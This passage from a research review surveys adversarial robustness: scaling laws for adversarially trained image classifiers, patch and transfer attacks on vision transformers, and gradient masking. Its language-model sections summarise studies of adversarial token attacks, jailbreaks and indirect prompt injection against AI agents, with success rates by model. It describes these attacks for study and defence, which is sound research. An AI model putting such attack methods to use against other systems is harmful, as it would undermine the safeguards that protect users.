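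Size also seems to help more when there is more training data. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 alone, and WideResNet-70-16 beat WideResNet-34-20 by 0.3 points. When they added real images, WideResNet-70-16 beat WideResNet-28-10 by 3.1 points. The second pair is farther apart in size, which accounts for some of the difference. But the added images raised WideResNet-70-16 by 8.7 points, more than any increase in size in the table did.

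The redesign in the last row, by Peng and colleagues, raised the score by 38 of the 10,000 test images, or about 0.4 points. Averaging a network's weights over the course of training, which leaves the design unchanged, gained 98 images for another wide ResNet on the leaderboard. The 0.4 points is not an estimate of what architecture contributes in general, because Peng and colleagues compared two similar networks. Larger design changes, such as replacing ReLU in ResNet-50, have had larger effects.

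The leaderboard also favors training over architecture, because dozens of groups spent years improving the training of wide ResNets and few people have tuned a recipe for any one redesign. It doesn't hold computation equal either. A larger network needs more operations to process the same images, so the size rows show the combined effect of size and extra computation. Names can also leave out design differences. The leaderboard lists Bartoldson and colleagues' networks simply as WideResNets, although all of them use the smooth activation SiLU. Finally, the gains can't be added up, since a better recipe may help a large network more than a small one.

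### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues ran the experiment that the leaderboard can only approximate. They trained eight wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula of a kind already common for language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{u}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{v}$$

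L is the loss on test images, a mixture of the losses with and without an attack. N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. F is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, with zero meaning no measurable difference. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. The third is a floor that only better images can lower, to a minimum of E.

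The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, whereas the usual rule for language models is 6 × N × D, with D counted in tokens. (A convolutional network reuses each weight at many positions, and every training step includes a ten-round attack.) Minimizing L for a fixed product of N and D gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B(1+F)^{u}}{D^{\beta}},\qquad N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

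where C is the computation available. At the best split, a slightly larger network and a slightly larger dataset would help equally. With good synthetic images the two exponents came out at 0.48 and 0.52, so someone with a hundred times the computation should use a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler version of the fit gave 0.73 and 0.27, because poor images run out of value sooner and a larger network becomes the better purchase.

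By this standard, the previous record holder, WideResNet-70-16, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights, on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for WideResNet-70-16, which is more than three times as large. A larger network is therefore more robust when the amount of data is fixed, but it can be less robust when the amount of computation is fixed.

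Their largest network, WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million samples with more than 10²¹ operations and reached 73.71%. In April 2026 it still had the highest confirmed score on RobustBench. Another entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. The leaderboard isn't a complete record of progress, since it lacks ViT-L/2, the transformer that reached 74.97%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares defended networks with ordinary ones, found no CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard later than 2024.

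If the formula holds far beyond the tested range, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best network needed.

The law is well supported within the tested range. It predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit, and it led to a smaller network that beat the record. The estimate of 10³⁰ is much less reliable, because it extends the curve by about nine orders of magnitude, and a small error in an exponent would change it greatly. The constants also describe only wide ResNets trained in one way. A better architecture could have a smaller A or a larger α and reach the same accuracy with much less compute, and Bartoldson and colleagues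 say that progress will require better architectures, among other things. Whether any architecture could lower the floor depends on what the floor consists of.

### When the attack changes the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the floor came from the images. They gave three members of the research team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network had misclassified. The people's accuracy averaged about 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. If the people and GPT-4 would have recognized all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% and 85.31%, respectively.

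An image counted as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image resemble another class, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

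More than a quarter of the best network's errors weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the right answer had changed. A better design can't be expected to fix those errors, so the standard test understates how close networks are to the best achievable score. But the other 1,902 errors are real failures, and people recognized most of the objects in those images.

The match between the human score and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but both numbers are rough. All three people were on the research team, and the 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness, since the images weren't designed to fool people. The score also comes from attacks on only one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

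There is also evidence that robust networks still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images to which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently assigned different classes, and asked 60 people which of the two classes each image showed. They used four classifiers in these pairs, and each agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be about half because a person's choice could match only one classifier in a pair, but none of the four did noticeably better than the rest. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

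The 90% plateau applies only to CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RobustBench lists WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images at 42.66% under the same perturbation budget. The same design and amount of synthetic data gave 70.69% on CIFAR-10, so task difficulty can matter more than any gain from size or training in the table.

### Larger images and web-scale data

Scale has helped more on larger photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), describes adversarial training of very large vision transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images. To reduce computation, they used a weak attack of two or three steps and trained mostly on images only 84 pixels wide, then finished with far fewer images at full resolution. ViT-g/14, which has about a billion weights, reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet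 at 4/255, beating the previous record by 11.4 points, and 83.9% accuracy on unaltered images.

Network size, data and training schedule all changed at once, so the record doesn't show how much of the gain came from size. The project's results in the *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* repository allow one cleaner comparison. ViT-H/14, the next size down, reached 69.8% with the same training and the same accuracy on unaltered images, so the last increase in size added 1.2 points.

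Reznik and colleagues' four classifiers also show a strong association between size and robustness. On the same thousand images, ResNet-101 (45 million weights) scored 42.2%, ViT-B/16 (87 million) scored 49.7%, and ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L (about 197 million each) scored 60.1% and 62.3%. ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule, so size alone doesn't explain its low score. The two largest networks are more closely matched. Swin-L, a transformer, leads ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, by 22 images, which is too few to say much about attention.

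*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that larger models did not bring proportionate gains across a collection of adversarially trained networks. The web-scale result is consistent with this, since it took billions of training samples to gain 11 points, and nearly three in ten attacked images still fooled the network.

Defended networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, and scale hasn't eliminated that loss. Bunzel matched defended networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The defended ones were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two were more accurate than their match, both by less than half a point.

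### More training images without adversarial training

Adversarial training on a billion images takes a lot of compute, so it would help if ordinary training on huge datasets were enough to make networks robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 public image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks used no gradients; they shifted colors, overlaid patterns of shapes, pasted in other objects, added blur and noise, or used artistic versions of the same objects. The test is therefore closer to the natural changes on which transformers did well than to AutoAttack.

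Taken separately, ten times as many images went with an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights went with one 13.4 points lower. But large models usually get large datasets, and the correlation between the two here was 0.59. Fitting both together gave

$$\text{attack success (\%)}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights})$$

so nearly all of the apparent benefit of data disappeared once size was taken into account.

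The formula leaves a lot unexplained. For SwinV2-L, a transformer with 198 million weights trained on 14 million images, it gives an attack success rate of about 30%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. For DINOv2-G, a transformer with 1.1 billion weights trained on 142 million carefully selected images, it gives about 20%, but the measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all. These gaps are about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's results to this selection, which is plausible, since two models trained on 155 times as many images did slightly worse. They also consider architecture important, but the 36 models differ in design, data, image resolution and training method, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

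Zimmerli and colleagues do not show that large ordinary models resist attacks designed against them, because they leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Shao and colleagues used such attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, including one with 304 million weights. Every classifier's accuracy fell to about zero at perturbations well below the standard budget.

### Size in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful experiment on language models, which used two model families. Pythia comes in ten sizes, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights as classifiers. All ten share the same basic design and training text, which makes Pythia a better test of size alone than anything on RobustBench. Qwen2.5 is a stronger and more modern family, and the models tested range from 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

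In six of the seven tasks, the model chose between two answers, such as whether an email is spam, whether a movie review is positive, or which of two words is longer. In the seventh, it had to refuse harmful requests. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input. One chose the tokens at random, one used the model's gradients to find effective tokens, and one searched without gradients. Howe and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had handled correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't make it look vulnerable.

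Without adversarial training, size helped on only some tasks. On movie reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On comparing word lengths, size made no visible difference. In Qwen2.5, size appeared to help with movie reviews and with judging whether an answer was harmful, but not with spam.

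Qwen2.5 models resisted the attacks on refusals better with each increase in size. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had safety training and larger models learn from it more efficiently. Their experiments with adversarial training support this. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

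Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, so they learned from fewer examples. But each round took more computation with a larger model, and the total was higher. Bartoldson and colleagues' smaller wide ResNet likewise made better use of a fixed amount of computation. Large models that started out more robust stayed ahead by about the same proportion, so adversarial training didn't widen their lead.

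Size had a clearer benefit when the attack changed. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on spam with the adversarial string at the end of the text, then moved the string to a point 90% of the way through. The large models kept most of their robustness, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. So larger models learned a somewhat more general defense, but it still depended on where the attacker put the string.

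Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders get for their computation. Suppose a defender spends D on adversarial training and an attacker needs A to keep succeeding 2% of the time. In their results, for each model size, approximately

$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, doubling D would force the attacker to spend only 41% more. If both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. The attacker had this advantage at every size they studied, and the exponent was even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

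For the same amount of defensive computation, larger models did take more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this continues. That is possible, but part of the increase comes from having to run a larger model on every attempt. The projection also depends on attackers continuing to use the same methods, which the history of image defenses gives little reason to expect.

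### Newer language models

An attack can take more computation on a larger model even when its success rate stays about the same. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computation needed to break Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and found similar success rates at all sizes. Larger models took up to 20 times as much computation to break with a gradient-based search, but only 2.8 times as much with a less demanding method that rewords the request. Running a 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 times as much computation as running a 0.5-billion-weight one. If the measurements include running the target, this difference could account for most of the 20-fold increase, and the rewording method may even have needed fewer attempts against the larger model. Either way, an attacker who can choose between the two methods will choose rewording because it takes less computation.

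Other comparisons also find no steady benefit from size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. Size did not predict robustness, and the ranking of the models changed with the method of judging success. The same problem could affect every comparison of this kind, because language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack's simple count of wrong labels.

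*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They had 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and were all trained on the same 26 million human preferences. The 3-billion-weight model was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that inserted sentences into an answer worked better as size increased. The models started from two slightly different generations of the Llama family, so size wasn't the only difference between them, but this comparison isolates size better than one across developers would.

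Developers rarely publish the sizes of the strongest commercial models, so researchers use scores on capability tests instead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried prompt injections on AI agents. Models with higher scores on a graduate-level science test were slightly less vulnerable, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the correlation would mean that capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in vulnerability between models.

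The pattern was clearer within the Claude family, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, the most capable model, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and their safety training may have differed. Although Lite is the name of a smaller tier, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and less vulnerable than the older Nova 1 Premier, which suggests better training. The competition's organizers concluded that model family and training recipe matter more than capability.

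*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, reached a similar conclusion. It describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, but the difference in their robustness was nowhere near proportionate. Newer models were generally not much more robust than older ones, despite large gains in capability.

A model's apparent robustness also depends on how capable its attacker is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable target therefore looks safer against a fixed attacker, but an unchanged target becomes easier to break as attackers improve, much as an image classifier's score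 falls when someone finds a better attack. This dependence on the attacker could explain why capability seems to help in some tests and not in others.

### Computation at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so reasoning for longer uses more computation without adding any weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. They did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect. In many settings, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. More reasoning did not help in some important cases, and they also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

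In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning improved robustness in smaller open models, as it had in OpenAI's models. They tested models including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, forcing them to reason for a set length. But they point out that the earlier experiments assumed an attacker who sees only the final answer. When the attacker could also read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, plausibly because each extra step is another chance for the model to write something the attacker wants. Hiding the steps only partly solves this, because a model may call outside tools while it reasons, and attackers have ways to extract hidden reasoning.

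Human attackers in the 2025 competition kept adapting their prompts, which is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. Longer reasoning neither helped nor hindered them much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and that longer reasoning made a negligible difference for o3-mini.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that these mixed results arise because extra computation helps a model follow its safety instructions only when the attacked input resembles what the model learned to handle in training. Adversarial training teaches a model to handle attacked inputs, so models that are already robust should gain the most from longer reasoning. The experiments included white-box attacks on the images given to models that take both images and text, and the robust models did gain more. Less robust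 models also began to benefit when the attacker had a smaller perturbation budget, which kept the attacked images closer to ordinary ones.

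## Does changing the architecture move the weakness to other attacks?

A new architecture might be less vulnerable to some kinds of attack but more vulnerable to others. Or it might be as easy to fool as the old one, but with different adversarial examples, so that examples made for one fail on the other. Researchers have tested both ideas on image classifiers, mostly by comparing transformers with ResNets.

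### Few pixels and small patches

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked the public versions of DeiT-S and ResNet-50, neither adversarially trained. They varied how many pixels the attacker could change and how tightly those pixels had to cluster. A patch is one of the 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, that DeiT-S cuts an image into. The attacker could change the chosen pixels by any amount, except in the first row.

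| What the attacker may change | Accuracy of DeiT-S | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by 0.001 | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| About 25 pixels, anywhere | 68.4% | 49.2% |
| About 25 pixels in one patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 200 pixels, anywhere | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| About 200 pixels in one patch | 16.6% | 26.5% |
| One whole patch (256 pixels) | 6.3% | 24.0% |

An attacker who can change 200 pixels does more damage to ResNet-50 by scattering them and more damage to DeiT-S by packing them into one square. The strength of the change also matters. When Fu and colleagues capped the changes within one patch at 8/255, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 16 points, but at 128/255 it trailed by 10.

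Some of these accuracy figures are too high because the search missed adversarial examples. ResNet-50 kept 49.2% accuracy when the 25 pixels could go anywhere, but only 38.5% when they had to fall within 32 patches. A thorough search would have lowered accuracy at least as much without the restriction, since it could still have chosen pixels within 32 patches. The two networks also had different training recipes.

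Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's recipe to remove training differences from the comparison. Among images that both networks classified correctly, one adversarial patch fooled DeiT-S 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6% of the time. Matching the augmentation therefore didn't remove the difference, although CutMix had been enough for Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 to match DeiT-S on textured patches. In a smaller matched pair, the transformer was easier to fool even with changes of 8/255 inside the patch (11.2% against 2.9% for ResNet-18). Fu and colleagues had found the opposite at that strength with public versions of the same pair. Training may explain part of that disagreement, but the two groups also chose the patch's position differently.

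### How one patch can sway the whole image

In an attention layer, each token (here, the list of numbers standing for one patch) is replaced by a weighted average over all tokens. The weight that token i gives to token j is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_{ik}}},\qquad z_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where the query q_i and the key k_j are lists of d_k numbers computed from the two tokens. DeiT-S has 197 tokens, one for each patch and one that collects evidence for the class. Suppose 196 of them have equal scores z. The remaining token gets half of the total weight if its score is higher by 5.3, and 99% if it is higher by 9.9. An attacker who controls a whole patch controls that token's key, and can try to raise its score for every query at once. In a convolutional layer the weights are fixed after training and each one reaches only nearby positions, so a patch has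 no comparable way of increasing its own influence.

The same flexibility helps against ordinary image corruption. When Gu and colleagues applied heavy blur, noise and similar corruption to 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. Attention maps showed that DeiT-S gave little weight to the corrupted patches but a lot to adversarial ones.

Cutting the image into patches accounts for some of the weakness, but probably not most of it. Moving the adversarial square to a random position, where it usually overlaps several patches, lowered its success against DeiT-S from 61.5% to 47.9%. MLP-Mixer also cuts images into patches but mixes them with fixed weights, and attacking a single patch fooled it only 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, which uses local attention windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks.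 Gu and colleagues also tried dividing the scores z by a temperature above 1, which makes it harder for one token to dominate. This made the attack less successful while reducing ordinary accuracy only slightly, but they tested it with an ordinary gradient attack, which can miss much of attention's weakness.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why. Once the attention weights are close to 0 or 1, small changes in the scores hardly move them, so the gradient through the weights is small. In the transformers they examined, it was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values being averaged. A standard attack therefore treats the attention weights as nearly constant and only changes what the patch contributes. Lovisotto and colleagues added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards high scores for the patch's key. On a ViT-B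 with images 384 pixels wide and a patch covering 0.17% of the image, this cut accuracy under attack from 13.2% to 1.9%.

They also found that queries tend to form one cluster and keys another, so moving a single key toward the queries can attract nearly all of them. The attention operation makes this weakness possible, but its severity depends on training, which produces the large weights that make the keys easier to exploit. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the matrix that compares queries with keys could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 175 afterwards.

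ResNet-50 kept 49.0% accuracy in Lovisotto and colleagues' tests of patch attacks, far more than any transformer at the same resolution. However, the patch was always in the top left corner, which favors the ResNet. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the center fool a ResNet much more often, even when the object is in a corner, while position makes little difference to DeiT.

### Stronger patch attacks and adversarial training

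The ResNet's advantage nearly disappears if the attacker can choose the position well. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tried 365 positions per image, some aligned with the transformer's patches and some straddling four of them, then used most of the computation on the most promising fifth. Accuracy fell to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50. XCiT-S, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches, did best, but its 4.1% is still too low to be useful protection against a single patch. For networks without adversarial training, the earlier gap of 18 points therefore mostly reflected how hard each network was to attack with a limited search.

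Croce and Hein then tested networks that were adversarially trained against per-pixel changes of 4/255. Only the first column below shows results for the kind of attack used in training. The few-pixel attack could change 100 pixels, and the frame attack could repaint a border two pixels wide.

| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Few pixels | Patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (with GELU) | 36.7% | 15.6% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 14.5% | 19.7% |
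| DeiT-S | 35.6% | 40.1% | 21.7% | 24.5% | 21.4% | 25.8% |
| XCiT-S | 41.7% | 45.3% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 18.7% |

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are nearly tied on the attack used in training, and DeiT-S, the transformer, is ahead on all the others, including patches. If attention had simply exchanged one weakness for another, the ResNet should have led on at least one attack. Fu and colleagues' results are less favorable to transformers. After adversarial training, their DeiT-Ti was about level with ResNet-18 against one patch (22.5% and 23.5%) but well behind against two (6.3% and 11.6%). Those networks were smaller and were trained with a faster form of adversarial training, so transformers may become less vulnerable to patches only when they are large enough or trained well enough.

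The results for ConvNeXt-T and DeiT-S look more like a real trade-off. ConvNeXt-T leads by 10.6 points on ℓ∞ attacks and trails by 7 to 13 points on all other attacks except patches. But the trade-off doesn't seem unavoidable, since Singh and colleagues' convolutional stem later raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ2 and ℓ1 scores without lowering its ℓ∞ score. The two networks in this table also had different training recipes.

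Changing one part at a time gives a cleaner test. Croce and Hein gave a series of networks the same short adversarial training and found two changes that behaved like shifts:

- Layer Scale, a learned multiplier on the output of each block, raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy from 36.5% to 37.9% and cut its ℓ2 accuracy from 36.7% to 29.5%.
- Replacing ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50 raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 28.1% to 29.6% and cut ℓ2 accuracy from 16.7% to 13.6%.

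The ℓ∞ gains are only 14 or 15 of the 1,000 test images, so they could be noise, but Layer Scale's ℓ2 loss is too large to dismiss. GELU's drawback depended on the rest of the network. In a ResNet-50 with a patch stem, GELU raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 6.0 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 2.2. So changing the architecture sometimes shifts the weakness to another kind of attack, but a designer can often avoid this by changing something else as well.

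### Attacks that work on only one family

Moving the weakness could also mean that each architecture has its own adversarial examples. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) made adversarial examples on one ImageNet classifier and tried them on another, using only images that both had classified correctly. The perturbation budget was about 16/255, and they reported the most successful of three attacks. BiT is a family of ResNets with extra pre-training and a different kind of normalization.

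| Made on | Fooled ViT-B/16 | Fooled BiT-152x4 | Fooled ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 26.9% | 43.7% |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 26.8% | 89.4% |

Attacks transferred well between two vision transformers and between two ordinary ResNets, but much less well between the two families. Attacks made on transformers worked better on ResNets than attacks made on ResNets did on transformers, as in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests with much smaller changes. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same asymmetry for attacks made without gradients.

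Attention can't fully explain why attacks transfer poorly between models, because attacks made on the smaller BiT rarely fooled ResNet-50 or the larger BiT, and all three are convolutional. Training clearly affects transfer too. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a vision transformer through a stand-in trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10. The target kept 92.4% accuracy when the stand-in started from random weights and 53% when it started from pre-trained ones. The stand-in had the same architecture both times, though without pre-training it was probably a poor classifier.

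Low transfer is weak evidence that a network is robust. Mahmood and colleagues' strongest attacks reduced every network in their study to 0% accuracy when the attacker had its weights. A low transfer rate means only that examples made on other networks don't exploit the target's own weaknesses. The rate also depends on how the attacker makes the examples. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) improved transfer by ignoring the gradients of the attention weights and altering only some of the patches at each step. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) improved it by attacking the predictions of all the transformer's blocks at once. Published transfer rates are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve.

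### Combining architectures

If attacks rarely work on both families, a defender might use one network from each. Mahmood and colleagues paired a vision transformer with a BiT and picked one at random to classify each image. On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on the transformer always fooled it but fooled the BiT only 26.3% of the time. These examples would then fool the pair about 63% of the time on average, which seems to leave it with 37% robust accuracy even though each network alone has none.

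An attacker who has the weights of both networks can do better by following a combined gradient:

$$g=\alpha_1\,\phi\odot\nabla_x L_{\text{transformer}}+\alpha_2\,\nabla_x L_{\text{BiT}}$$

Here φ emphasizes the pixels the transformer attends to, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and α₁ and α₂ weight the two networks. According to the supplemental material to *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, equal weights on CIFAR-10 left the BiT with 0.1% accuracy and the transformer with 94.9%, so the pair appeared to have 47.5% robust accuracy. With nearly all the weight on the transformer, both had about 25% accuracy. On ImageNet, both had 12% or 13%. Testing only equal weights would have greatly overestimated the defense.

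The pair did much better when the attacker had no access to its weights. One attack used only the predicted class and could make 10,000 queries per image. The pair's robust accuracy against it was 66.5 points higher than a single network's on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. Another attacker trained a substitute network on the pair's predictions for all the CIFAR-10 training images, then attacked the substitute. The pair kept 57% accuracy on the resulting images, a gain of 26.2 points.

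Those gains are useful if the weights stay secret, but they may overstate what the different architectures contribute. Choosing a network at random makes the answers inconsistent, which can disrupt an attack that searches for the point where the answer changes. An attacker could average out some of that noise by repeating each query. In the other test, the attacker trained only one stand-in model, a transformer. An attacker who guessed that the defense combined two architecture families could train a stand-in for each and attack both together.

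### Adversarial training makes attacks transfer better

Adversarial training seems to reduce the differences between architectures that such ensembles rely on. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, then used four small ones to attack eight large ones. They did the same with ordinary versions, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average accuracy of adversarially trained targets, so lower numbers mean better transfer:

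| Direction of the attack | Made on ordinary networks | Made on adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 46.7% | 9.0% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 54.9% | 19.3% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 49.4% | 23.8% |
| Transformer to transformer | 48.3% | 6.9% |

Attacks generated using adversarially trained networks did far more damage in every direction. They also did somewhat more damage to ordinary targets, reducing their average accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for attacks from ordinary networks. There were exceptions among closely related networks. For example, attacks from the ordinary ViT-Tiny worked better against the ordinary ViT-B/16 than attacks from the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny did.

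Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same visible parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so an attack on those parts works on many networks. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, in which adversarial training discards brittle patterns. The architecture still matters, because accuracy under attacks from the same family was about half that under attacks from other families, or less.

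The attack budget was eight times the 2/255 used in training, and a direct attack at only 5/255 left most of these networks with less than 13% accuracy. The experiment shows that adversarially trained networks are good tools for an attacker, but it doesn't show that they are easy to fool within the budget they were trained for. Awad and colleagues attacked single networks, so it remains to be tested how much black-box protection a mixed ensemble keeps when all its members are adversarially trained.

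## Do defenses built into the network survive attacks designed for them?

Most of the networks compared so far were built for ordinary accuracy and tested for robustness later. Some other networks include parts added specifically to resist attacks. These parts can considerably raise a network's score on a standard test, but most or all of the gain usually disappears under an attack designed for them, because they only made adversarial examples harder to find.

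### How k-winners-take-all misleads gradient search

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with an activation function that keeps the k largest numbers a layer produces and sets the others to zero. In their most robust networks, k was a tenth of the number of outputs in the layer.

Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.99 and 1.50, and k is 1. The next layer receives 3.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the first two numbers into 2.99 and 3.00, the next layer receives 0, 3.00 and 0 instead. ReLU doesn't cause jumps like this, because a unit's output is already close to zero when it switches off. In a deep network, a jump in one layer also causes more jumps in later layers.

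Each step of PGD therefore lands beyond a jump, where the gradient it followed no longer describes the loss. Xiao and colleagues intended this, aiming to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They proved that, in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input will almost certainly change which numbers the layer keeps. They also argued that the network can still learn because changing the weights causes far fewer jumps than changing the image.

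On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 50.7% accuracy under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. Without adversarial training, the figures were 13.1% and 0%. They also found that attacks transferred from a separately trained copy did less damage than gradient attacks on the network itself; the reverse would have been a common warning sign of gradient masking. However, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so this test can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

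Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the defense for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Plotted along a line from an image, the loss stayed roughly flat, jumped, and went flat again, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. The attack budget of 8/255 is about 3% of that range, so an attacker can cross many jumps.

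Their solution was to follow the slope of an average instead:

$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]$$

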